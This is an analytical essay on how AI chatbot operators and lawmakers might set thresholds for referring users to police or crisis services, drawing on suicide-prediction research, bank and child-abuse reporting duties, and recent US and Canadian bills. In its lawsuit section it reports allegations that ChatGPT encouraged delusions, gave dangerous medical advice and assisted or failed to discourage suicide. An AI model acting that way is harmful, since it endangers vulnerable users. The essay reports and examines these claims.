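OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative whom the company may alert after human review. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the alert mentions a concerning discussion of self-harm but includes no text from the chat. OpenAI aims to review each case in less than an hour. A false alarm does less harm if the user chose the contact and the contact can't read the conversation, so this alert can have a lower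 threshold than one sent to someone the user didn't choose.

### The arithmetic of rare violence

Suppose 100 of a service's 1 billion users are planning an attack. The service's classifier flags 90% of them and 1 in 10,000 of the other users. Reviewers then escalate 90% of the real cases flagged and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real planners | Other users | Share who are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
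| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |

The classifier's specificity is 99.99%, far better than in the earlier examples, but it still produces more than 1,100 false alarms for each real planner it flags. Review removes 99% of these false alarms and takes about 8,300 hours, assuming five minutes per account. After both stages, the operator would refer about twelve harmless users for each real planner referred, and would miss 19 of the 100 real planners.

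A precision of 7.5% is below the 20% threshold in the previous table, so the operator shouldn't refer all these users if the planned attacks are stabbings like the boy's. If the attacks are mass shootings, and preventing one is worth ten times as much as preventing a stabbing, the threshold falls to 2% and referring all the users is better than referring none.

The calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that a user who fools the classifier is no more likely than anyone else to fool a reviewer. This is optimistic, because both stages may mistake a realistic thriller draft for a plan or miss a planner who poses as a novelist. If reviewers find the false alarms convincing enough to pass on 5% of them instead of 1%, the operator will refer about 5,000 harmless users, and precision will fall to 1.6%.

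A stricter classifier might find only 50% of the planners but wrongly flag one user in a million. After the same review, the operator would refer 45 real planners and about 10 other users. To compare the two systems, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues' measure of net benefit subtracts the false alarms from the real cases, after multiplying the false alarms by C ÷ B:

- If B is 4 times C (a threshold of 20%), the original system scores 81 − 250 = −169, which is worse than doing nothing. The stricter one scores 45 − 2.5 = 42.5.
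- If B is 49 times C (a threshold of 2%), the original system scores about 61 and the stricter one about 45.

Nobody can say which system is better without deciding how bad a missed attack is compared with an unneeded referral. For the same reason, OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter could be too many or too few.

### Forty years of suicide prediction

Psychiatrists have argued about this trade-off for decades. In a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny, 96.3% of the predictions that a patient was at high risk of suicide were false alarms, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) says that all later studies that followed patients over time had similar results.

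Machine learning programs that predict suicide still miss many deaths and raise many false alarms. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the programs flagged 45% of those who died by suicide (the sensitivity) and 5% of those who did not (a specificity of 95%). Assuming a base rate of 0.7% a year, about 6% of the people flagged would die by suicide.

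A program's precision, the share of the people it flags who go on to have the outcome, depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Spittal and colleagues calculated the precision of a program that is ten times as likely to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who won't. It would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide among people who have recently left hospital after self-harm, and 66% for further self-harm in that same group.

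They concluded that these programs are too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment. But whether a precision of 6% is too low depends on the treatment. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues had already calculated how accurate a program needs to be in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021). They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor and counted a program as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in good health.

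| | Follow-up phone calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Precision needed for predicting an attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision needed if the treatment works half as well | 1.6% | 3.4% |

Therapy prevents about three times as many attempts as phone calls do but costs eleven times as much, so it needs a more precise program. Halving either treatment's effect roughly doubles the precision needed, as the formula predicts.

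Ross and colleagues compared these results with three existing programs, whose sensitivity was between 26% and 48% at the same specificity. All three might be accurate enough to select people for phone calls, and at least one for therapy. American guidelines also set a low threshold for blood thinners, recommending them for people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of a stroke passes somewhere between 0.6% and 2%. The evidence on treatment is the weak point, because most of it comes from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. The same calls may do less for people whom a program identified from a doctor's records.

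Spittal and colleagues also objected that, at a sensitivity below 50%, most of the people who will attempt suicide get no treatment because the program rates them as low risk. They would offer care to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm, without ranking them first. A chatbot operator could similarly always show every user a helpline link. This would need no classifier and would miss no warnings, though many users would probably stop noticing the link.

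In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) defend prediction, arguing that low precision may not matter if a false alarm does no harm and the treatment has other benefits. Fazel helped to develop one of the tools they discuss, but the formula supports their argument, since a precision of 6% is high enough to justify a phone call but far too low to justify locking someone in a ward.

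The quality of the research is a better reason for doubt. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 models. Researchers had tested only 14 of them on new groups of patients, and five of those performed well. Developers had checked whether the predicted probabilities matched what happened for only 15 models, and anyone applying the threshold formula would need to know whether they match.

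These percentages don't apply directly to chatbots. The medical programs mostly use health records to predict what a patient will do over the following months, whereas a chatbot's classifier analyzes what the user is writing now, usually without access to their medical history.

### Who pays for a mistake?

In the biopsy example, the same man faces both the missed cancer and the biopsy, so he can decide which he fears more. A novelist who gets an unneeded police visit gains nothing from it, because referrals benefit strangers whom someone else might have attacked. The formula adds up these gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Trusted Contact partly avoids this problem for suicide, since the user who risks an unwanted alert is also the one it might save, and has agreed to the alerts.

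The company that sets the threshold does not directly bear the harm from missed warnings or false alarms. It does pay for reviewers, and it may lose users or face a lawsuit, so it has a reason to refer too few people unless the law penalises missed warnings. If the law penalises only missed warnings, the company has a reason to refer too many people, which is a common complaint about older reporting duties.

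The system can also harm people it never flags. Diab, for example, expects some users to stop confiding in chatbots. A careful threshold might reassure some of them, but others will object to the scanning itself. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg subtract the harm of a medical test from its net benefit. If scanning a billion people's conversations does more harm in total than the referrals prevent, no threshold can make the system worthwhile.

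A more basic objection is that some harms violate rights, and even a large benefit to others doesn't excuse them. If preventing an attack were worth 10,000 unneeded police visits, the threshold would be 0.01%. By that standard, police should visit all of the roughly 100,000 users flagged in the rare-violence example, without waiting for a review. Most people would probably say that a chance of less than one in a thousand doesn't justify sending officers to someone's home, even if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm.

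But victims have a right to life, and the authorities do act on small probabilities when the danger is great. They may evacuate a school after a bomb threat even though most such threats are hoaxes. But an evacuation inconveniences everyone for an hour or two, while a police visit singles out one person as a suspect. The rights objection therefore supports requiring a minimum probability for referrals, however large the benefit, but it gives little reason to restrict helpline messages.

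For catastrophes, nobody knows the numbers well. Suppose that delaying a model's release would certainly prevent a catastrophe but would do as much harm as 100 deaths, perhaps because it also delayed medical research. If the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, the delay is worthwhile at a probability above 10%. If it would kill 10 million, the threshold is 0.001%. Experts whose estimates of the probability ranged from 0.02% to 2% would all reject the delay in the first case and support it in the second, so the answer depends entirely on the death toll, which they can't predict.

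The formula is still useful for precautions that do little harm. A safeguard that worked as well as the delay and did a thousandth of the harm would be worthwhile under every combination of those estimates. For precautions that do a lot of harm, developers have to rely more on tests of what a model can do, with a safety margin.

### Ratios, caps and workloads

One reply to these objections is to state the ratio openly. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard for referrals could mean a probability of 10% or 60%. A 10% threshold would imply that a missed attacker is nine times as bad as an unneeded referral, while a 60% threshold would imply that the missed attacker is the lesser harm, which hardly anyone would defend if the company stated it. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* notes that a treatment threshold implicitly contains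 such a ratio, so a company that sets a referral threshold is using one even if it refuses to publish it.

People will disagree about the right ratio, but they don't always have to settle on an exact figure. In the rare-violence example, the stricter classifier is better if preventing an attack is worth fewer than about 28 unneeded referrals, and the original is better if it is worth more. A regulator would only have to decide whether the value is above or below 28. Stating the ratio doesn't answer the rights objection, though, because a regulator that publishes its ratio can still sacrifice the novelist.

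The law could protect harmless users by limiting how many of them an operator refers to the police, and require the operator to find as many of the users really planning harm as possible within that limit. For a mild response such as a helpline message, a limit on missed warnings makes more sense. The law could, for example, require a sensitivity of at least 90%, meaning that the operator detects at least 90% of real cases, and then require it to reduce false alarms as far as possible.

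The cap on false alarms has to suit the base rate. Ross and colleagues' main results hold specificity at 95%, which is reasonable for offering phone calls to patients, but among a billion chatbot users it would allow 50 million false alarms. A cap also implies a limit on how many unneeded referrals are acceptable to find one more planner. If raising the cap from 10 unneeded referrals to 1,000 would let the operator find 36 more planners, a legislature that refuses to raise it has decided, perhaps rightly, that finding each one isn't worth about 28 unneeded referrals. The legislature should understand that tradeoff when it sets the cap.

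Developers can also limit the number of cases to what reviewers can handle. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) describes adjusting a classifier's threshold to fit limited resources. If the reviewers in the rare-violence example had time for only 20,000 of the 100,000 flagged accounts, they would read the ones with the highest scores. This is better than letting a queue grow until nobody reads the urgent cases in time.

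If the threshold is based on how many cases reviewers can handle, it depends on how busy they are. After a widely reported shooting, users might write about violence far more often, and a threat that would have reached a reviewer the week before could go unread. The company could also reduce its obligations by employing fewer reviewers. A regulator could prevent this by setting the threshold first and requiring the company to hire enough staff to review every case above it, with a temporary exception for sudden surges.

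## What have older reporting duties shown?

Banks, doctors, teachers and therapists had reporting duties long before AI companies did. Most of these duties penalize failing to report a real case but not reporting a harmless one, so they show how companies might behave under a similar duty to report dangerous chatbot users. The evidence is uneven because states that adopt a reporting duty usually differ in other ways from states that don't.

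### Millions of suspicious transactions

American banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A report is due, usually within 30 days, when a bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules.

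According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which are required whether or not the transaction seems suspicious.

The penalties all encourage institutions to file more reports. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters says regulators have punished institutions for missing or late reports, but he has never heard of a punishment for filing too many.

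Investigators do use the reports. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators had at least one filing linked to the main subject, though only 11.7% of their cases began with a filing. The reports are therefore most useful as records on people already under investigation, and a bank's report can still be valuable years later. But a company that refers a user who is planning a shooting needs the police to act before the attack.

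Nobody knows how many of the 4.8 million reports an investigator ever reads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FinCEN receives little data on how the police use them, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. Banks and other businesses also filed roughly 167 million cash reports between 2014 and 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Agencies accessed about 5.4% of those through FinCEN's portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). "If everything is important, then nothing is important," said an IRS investigator quoted on the problem of volume in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*.

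### How high fines can empty a report of meaning

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem. A bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a high or low signal of money laundering, and then decides whether to file a report. The government can see whether the bank reported, but not the signal. It investigates some transactions and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report. The bank's only cost for reporting an honest customer is the paperwork.

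A bank that has seen the signal will therefore report a transaction if:

chance that it is laundering × chance that the government would uncover it anyway × fine > cost of filing

Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal about each transaction is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that a report costs $50 to file and that the government uncovers a tenth of the laundering that banks don't report. A transaction with a high signal then has a 1 in 12 chance of being laundering, so the bank will report it if the fine for failing to report laundering is above $6,000. A transaction with a low signal has a 1 in 892 chance, and the bank will report that too if the fine is above $446,000.

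| Fine | Reports | Real cases reported | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100,000 | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| $500,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

With the higher fine, the bank reports 10 more real cases and 8,910 more honest customers. The government now knows no more than it would if the bank had never filed a report. In Takáts's model, the share of launderers whom the government prosecutes also falls back to what it would be without reports.

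Oddly, the fine should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those harder and a bank that stays silent is more likely to get caught. If the government in the example uncovered a fifth of unreported laundering instead of a tenth, a fine of $223,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything. A legislature that responded to a terrorist attack by raising both the fines and the number of investigators could easily cause banks to report too much.

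Takáts thought this had happened in the United States. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Bank reports grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and 45,000 a year afterwards, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. The figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. He proposed lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period without fines for banks with a good record.

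The model depends on the report being a bare yes or no. An AI company can attach the conversation, so the police can judge for themselves which users look most dangerous, though this intrudes more on the users' privacy. On the other hand, planned attacks are far rarer than laundering is in this example, so referrals would start with lower precision.

American regulators are now trying to reduce low-value reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and four other agencies told banks that a cash transaction near $10,000 isn't suspicious in itself, and that they don't have to document a decision not to report. A bank that has to justify only its decisions not to report will find it easier to file. But without a record of those decisions, an inspector will find it harder to tell whether the bank dismissed a case or never noticed it.

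In April 2026 FinCEN also proposed judging banks' programmes by how effective they are. Treasury officials complained that existing rules too often measure success by the volume of paperwork, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

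### More people with a duty to report

Every US state requires some professionals, such as doctors and teachers, to report suspected child abuse. Some states require every adult to do so, a policy known as universal mandatory reporting. The duty usually applies once a person reasonably suspects abuse.

*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho and colleagues, 2017) compared states with and without universal reporting, using data on 204,414 children reported as victims of physical abuse in 2013. States with universal reporting had no higher rate of reports or of confirmed reports. Non-professionals made a larger share of the reports in those states, and each report was less likely to be confirmed. This drop was almost twice as large for reports from non-professionals as for those from professionals.

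Child Trends, an American research organisation, similarly concluded from 2019 data that mandated reporting policies don't, overall, promote accurate detection of neglect.

Both studies compare states whose laws were not randomly assigned, and Ho and colleagues had only one year of data. A state may have adopted universal reporting because it had a problem with hidden abuse, which would make the law's benefit look smaller. Confirmation is also an unreliable measure of whether abuse occurred. Agencies confirmed only 17% of reports in 2020, according to *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias*, but some unconfirmed reports were real cases without enough evidence. *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes* cites population studies in which the real number of abused children is substantially higher than the official number.

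The closest AI equivalent to universal reporting would be a duty on every operator, including a three-person company with no trained reviewers. The American results are a reason to start with the large companies that already employ investigators. They are weaker evidence on whether those investigators should have a duty, because doctors and teachers have one in both groups of states.

Even trained people disagree about what counts as a reasonable suspicion. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared American paediatricians with German ones, who have no general duty to report. It concluded that doctors' inconsistency affected reporting more than the law did. A classifier would apply the same cut-off to everyone, but the people who review its flags might be as inconsistent as the doctors.

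Adding a new sign to the list can also greatly change the figures. Investigations prompted by reports from American medical professionals have risen in recent years. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* notes that a key reason may be a wider duty to report infants exposed to drugs before birth. The higher totals therefore may not mean that abuse has increased.

### Did duty-to-warn laws cause more killings?

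After the *Tarasoff* ruling on therapists whose patients threaten someone, states adopted duties to warn at different times and in different forms. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) uses those differences to estimate how the duties affected homicide. Its fixed-effects model compares each state with itself before and after the change, which accounts for lasting differences between states, and also adjusts for national trends.

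Edwards found that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. In a state of 10 million, that would be about 40 more homicides a year. He attributes the increase to some patients avoiding treatment that would have prevented violence, because they know the therapist may have to report them. Homicides could also rise if therapists avoid asking about violence or turn away patients who seem dangerous.

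The estimated 5% rise in homicides is surprisingly large. Suppose people with a serious mental illness commit a tenth of all homicides. The laws would then have to increase killings by this group by half, even though many people in it never see a therapist. States also adopted the laws during decades when homicide rose and fell sharply for other reasons, such as the crack cocaine trade. Edwards reports that the result held up in several checks, but the mechanism is still a guess because state homicide rates can't show what patients told their therapists.

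If reporting duties do drive patients away from treatment, the effect might be stronger for chatbots in one respect, because a user can switch to another service in a minute. But Edwards's argument also requires that the lost treatment would have prevented violence. Although therapy sometimes does, nobody has shown that talking to a chatbot does, so driving a dangerous user away from one may do less harm.

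### Reports of child-abuse images

American law requires online providers to report child-abuse images they learn of but not to search for them, partly for constitutional reasons. If Congress required the searches, a court might treat the provider as an agent of the government, and a defendant could then try to exclude the evidence because there was no warrant.

Many large providers search anyway. The CyberTipline clearinghouse received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, though much of the fall came from a new way of bundling duplicates. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the same months of 2025, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 700 a day, compared with a recent average of about two a day for OpenAI's referrals to the police over other threats.

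Part of the gap exists because known images are easier to detect than threats. The figures don't measure how many offenders or children are involved, because an image that appears in several accounts can lead to several reports, and OpenAI also counts follow-up reports.

In 2024 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory published interviews with police officers, technology companies and clearinghouse staff. Officers valued the reporting system, which had led them to children in danger, but they were overwhelmed. They struggled most to decide which reports to investigate first, because two could look almost identical even though only one would lead to a person abusing a child. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the image. If nobody at the company had looked at a file before sending it, the police often needed a warrant to open it.

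Some of these reports are also false alarms in a legal sense. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 tips from the clearinghouse in 2024 and found that nearly half didn't describe a crime under German law.

AI companies have already added to the problem. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the clearinghouse had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found the images in data it collected to train its models. Amazon said it set its detection threshold low to avoid missing anything. Such reports could meet the legal duty without helping anyone find a child. The clearinghouse said it couldn't act on them because they didn't show where the images came from.

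A mistaken report can do lasting harm even when the police handle it well. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, *The New York Times* reported in 2022.

### Software that reads pupils' writing

School monitoring is probably the closest precedent for scanning chatbot conversations, because schools use software that looks for signs of self-harm and violence in ordinary writing. A federal law requires American schools that receive certain internet subsidies to monitor pupils' online activity. It doesn't require them to use AI, but many districts have bought programs that scan emails, documents and searches on school accounts.

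The Associated Press found in 2025 that a program called Gaggle had flagged nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials decided that almost two thirds were not a problem, including more than 200 from homework. A precision of about one in three is good compared with the earlier examples. Gaggle looks for fairly common problems as well as rare ones, and its staff screen the flags before the school receives them. The figures don't show how many pupils in trouble the program missed.

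Some of the mistakes were serious. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat on her school account. According to her mother, the police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Tennessee requires schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school, which leaves staff little room to dismiss a joke. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led officials to send children for involuntary psychiatric examinations 72 times. Some of those children may have needed an examination, but the total doesn't show how many.

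Monitoring software has also led to rescues. *The New York Times* described a 16-year-old in Missouri who wrote to a friend, on a school laptop, that she planned to overdose. The software alerted a school counsellor, who called the police. By the time an officer woke her mother, the girl had taken about 15 pills, but they got her to hospital.

Preventing one suicide can justify many unneeded conversations with a counsellor, but it is harder to judge whether it justifies arrests. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, interviewed school staff in 2023 and heard of pupils at risk of suicide whom nobody would have identified without the programs. They found hardly any research on how accurate the programs were or whether they reduced harm overall.

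### Where a duty found more cases

The best evidence in favour of a reporting duty comes from Western Australia. In 2009 the state began to require doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues (2016) compared the three years before the law with the four years after it, counting only reports from those professions:

| Average per year | Before the law | After the law |
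|---|---:|---:|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 |
| Investigations | 451 | 1,363 |
| Confirmed cases | 160 | 327 |

Under the law, the authorities identified twice as many abused children as before, an increase of 167 a year. The share of reports that they confirmed fell from 24% to 13%, and only about 9% of the additional reports led to a confirmed case. The law would look like a failure if judged by precision alone, because precision doesn't measure how many more children were found.

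The extra reports strained the system at first, and the share that the authorities investigated fell for two years before recovering. There was no comparison state, so publicity about abuse may explain some of the increase, but a doubling is hard to dismiss. Unlike universal reporting in the United States, the law covered only one kind of abuse and applied only to people who work with children or investigate crimes. A duty on AI companies would resemble this law more than universal reporting if it covered only serious threats that trained reviewers had already examined.

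Some evidence from banking is also favourable. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied 736 banks in Italy in 2012 and 2013. The authorities inspected 325 of them, and the researchers compared changes in reporting at these banks with changes at similar uninspected banks. Inspections increased the number of reports by about 18%. Each inspected bank filed about 1.6 more low-risk and 1.7 more high-risk reports per quarter, as rated by Italy's financial intelligence unit, whereas Takáts's fears implied that the additional reports would be mostly worthless.

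Almost all of the increase came from inspections that ended in a reprimand or stronger action. The authorities didn't choose the banks at random, and the researchers work for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections. Their result also doesn't contradict the model. Takáts predicted that pressure would improve reporting up to a point, and the banks that received reprimands had probably been reporting too little.

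AI companies may be in the same position today. In North America they face no fine for not reporting a threat, so a moderate penalty could improve the quality of their referrals, but a very large one might ruin it.

### Do people confide less when someone is watching?

None of these figures includes people who said nothing because they feared a report. *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, which concerns teenage survivors of sexual assault, points out that mandatory reporting applies whether or not the survivor wants it. A teenager who wants medical care but not a police investigation may tell nobody.

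Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011) measured the effect in an American infantry brigade after a tour in Iraq, comparing answers in the army's routine health screening with answers in an anonymous survey. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in the anonymous survey. The routine screening went on their record and could affect their careers, so a chatbot user who risks only a hotline notice has much less reason to stay silent.

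Pupils describe a similar reaction to monitoring software. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, nearly six in ten said they didn't share their true thoughts online because they knew they were being monitored. Surveys like this rely on pupils' own accounts, which may differ from what they actually write.

There is little direct evidence about chatbots. In the closest experiment, from 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness, regardless of who was really in control. A notice that employees may read a conversation could therefore make people less willing to confide in a chatbot. The experiment didn't involve reports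 to the police or to parents, and it predates modern chatbots.

This effect won't show up in an operator's accuracy figures, because sensitivity is measured only on cases that users disclose. In the first section's example, lowering the cut-off from the middle to the low setting raised the number of real cases flagged from 900 to 970 out of 1,000. If the extra false alarms led more than about 7% of users in crisis to stop disclosing it, the operator would find fewer of them than before, even though its measured sensitivity would still be 97%.

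## Who should set the threshold, and who should check it?

Reporting duties in banking and child protection have worked worst where the law punished missed cases and ignored false alarms. To avoid repeating this with AI, a legislature has to decide who chooses the threshold and who can examine the results. It has five main designs to choose from:

| Design | Example | Who chooses the threshold | Typical failure |
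|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the statute | Adam's Law: one-hour limit on a child's chat session | Legislature | It measures what is easy to count |
| Verbal standard | Adam's Law: "credible and imminent threat" | Company, and later perhaps a court | Companies interpret the words differently |
| Accuracy target | New York's proposed rules on estimating users' ages | Regulator | Companies tune their systems to the test |
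| Published company threshold | Safety frameworks under Illinois's SB 315 | Company | Companies make vague promises |
| Liability after the fact | State attorneys general's suits against OpenAI | Judge or jury | It comes after the harm |

### Numbers and words

Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits a child's session with a companion chatbot to one hour and total daily use to two hours, unless a parent changes the settings. Anyone who times a child's use can check whether the operator complies, and the operator can't reinterpret the limit. But a child isn't noticeably safer after 59 minutes than after 61. Illinois's threshold of 10^26 computing operations has the same weakness, because a developer that learns to train models more efficiently could build a dangerous one below it.

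A legislature couldn't sensibly put a classifier score in a statute. Scores have no common scale, so one company's 0.70 might correspond to another's 0.40, and either could change when the company retrains its classifier.

A threshold written in words can cover cases that nobody foresaw. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require an operator to act if it "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

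However, this duty begins only when the operator "determines" that the threat exists. A company whose reviewers seldom reach that conclusion will seldom have to act. A court might eventually clarify the wording, but probably in a case where a child has already been hurt.

### Targets and promises

A regulator can set an accuracy target, which limits errors but lets the company choose the method. New York's proposed rules do this for estimating users' ages, which is convenient to test because testers can recruit people whose ages they know. For crisis detection, a rule might require a system to find 85% of real cases and interrupt no more than one in 500 harmless conversations. An operator with 10 million conversations a month could then interrupt about 20,000 harmless ones, and the public could debate whether that is too many.

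The regulator would need to keep some test conversations secret so that companies couldn't tune their classifiers to the test. It would also need separate targets for explicit and indirect statements, because a target of 85% may be easy to meet for statements like "I want to kill myself" and impossible for ones like "After Friday nobody has to worry about me."

Frontier AI laws let developers choose their own capability thresholds but can penalise them for breaking their own frameworks. In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Developers know their models better than legislators do, and they can revise a threshold within weeks when a new ability appears.

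But a promise without a number is hard to break, so these penalties give companies a reason to stay vague. This may partly explain why the published frameworks scored badly in SaferAI's assessment. A legislature could require every threshold to include a number without choosing the number itself.

### Suing after the harm

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with the states.

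Suits like these don't need a legislature to define a threshold in advance, and they can reveal what a company knew. Adam's Law takes its name from Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 at the age of 16. His parents allege in their own suit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of which scored above 90%. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the figures are right, the classifier detected the danger, and the failure lay in what the company did with the scores.

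Courts see an unusual selection of cases, though. A jury would read the conversations that ended in a death but not the thousands of similar ones that ended harmlessly, so the warning signs would look clearer to the jurors than they did to a reviewer at the time. A company that expects such trials has a reason to report defensively, as banks do.

Under Adam's Law, a child who suffers actual harm from certain violations, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue for damages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. According to the bill's history on CalMatters, earlier versions also allowed punitive damages, but the legislature removed them.

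These designs work better in combination. Numerical thresholds are good for deciding which companies a law covers. Helpline notices are numerous enough for a regulator to measure error rates, so an accuracy target suits them. Police referrals are rare enough for trained people to examine each one, so a standard expressed in words is more practical there. The law can then hold companies liable if they ignore their own findings.

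### Two clauses in one Canadian bill

Section 37 of Canada's Bill C-34 would require social media services to label synthetic content, meaning images, video and audio that people could mistake for real recordings. When judging a service's measures, the regulator would have to consider how well they label synthetic content and how well they avoid "incorrectly labelling" other content. It would also have to consider what is technically feasible, the size of the service and what the operator can afford.

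If a service labels 95% of synthetic videos but also wrongly labels 10% of real ones, subsection 37(2) would give the regulator a clear basis for objecting to that error rate.

Section 51, on chatbot users in crisis, contains no such list. A chatbot that ended every conversation containing the word "die" might satisfy it, and nothing in the section would direct the regulator to count the people interrupted needlessly. Under the House of Commons of Canada text, several other duties also don't require measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", but the crisis duty has no equivalent limit. Someone whose video is mislabelled would therefore have more protection than someone whose chatbot ends the conversation while she is describing her father's death.

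The drafters may have worried that a balancing test would give operators an excuse to miss suicidal users. Parliament could address that worry by adding a subsection to section 51 that requires the Commission to consider both how well the measures identify users in crisis and how well they avoid interrupting others, but to give more weight to missed crises. The Commission must already take privacy and freedom of expression into account when it writes regulations, but a regulation can't normally override the words of the act.

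For police referrals, Section 17 of the bill would instead require the Commission to publish guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP. A public body would write the standard, but the operator wouldn't have to follow it.

### What the new audits cover

California and Illinois will both require outside audits, though of different things:

| | Adam's Law | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
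| Who needs an audit | Operators of companion chatbots that children can use; exempt until 2032 if annual revenue is below $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| First audit | By January 1, 2029, or before a later launch | From January 1, 2028 |
| Frequency | Every two years, and before some riskier updates | Every year |
| Subject | Whether the operator has and follows child-safety policies | Whether the developer complies with the framework requirements |
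| What the public sees | A high-level summary | A summary and a redacted report |

Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detection. An operator could pass an Adam's Law audit by writing, testing and following a crisis protocol, even if the protocol missed half the children in danger. The auditor's report must describe the tests of each safeguard, so a careful auditor could mention the missed cases, but the law doesn't define them as a failure.

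The exception for riskier updates is also weak. An operator needs a new audit before a substantial update only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator whose careless assessment finds no increase would therefore avoid the audit.

Earlier versions of the bill would have required auditors to send their full reports to California's attorney general. The final law requires operators to send only a summary, though the attorney general can request the full report "for cause". But the evidence that would justify a request may be in the full report.

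The law's audit section has two versions. The longer one requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. The shorter one omits these requirements and applies if another law, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom has signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry and independence standards for AI auditors. The shorter version will probably apply, and the quality of the audits will then depend heavily on AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed SB 813, which covers organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law.

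In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

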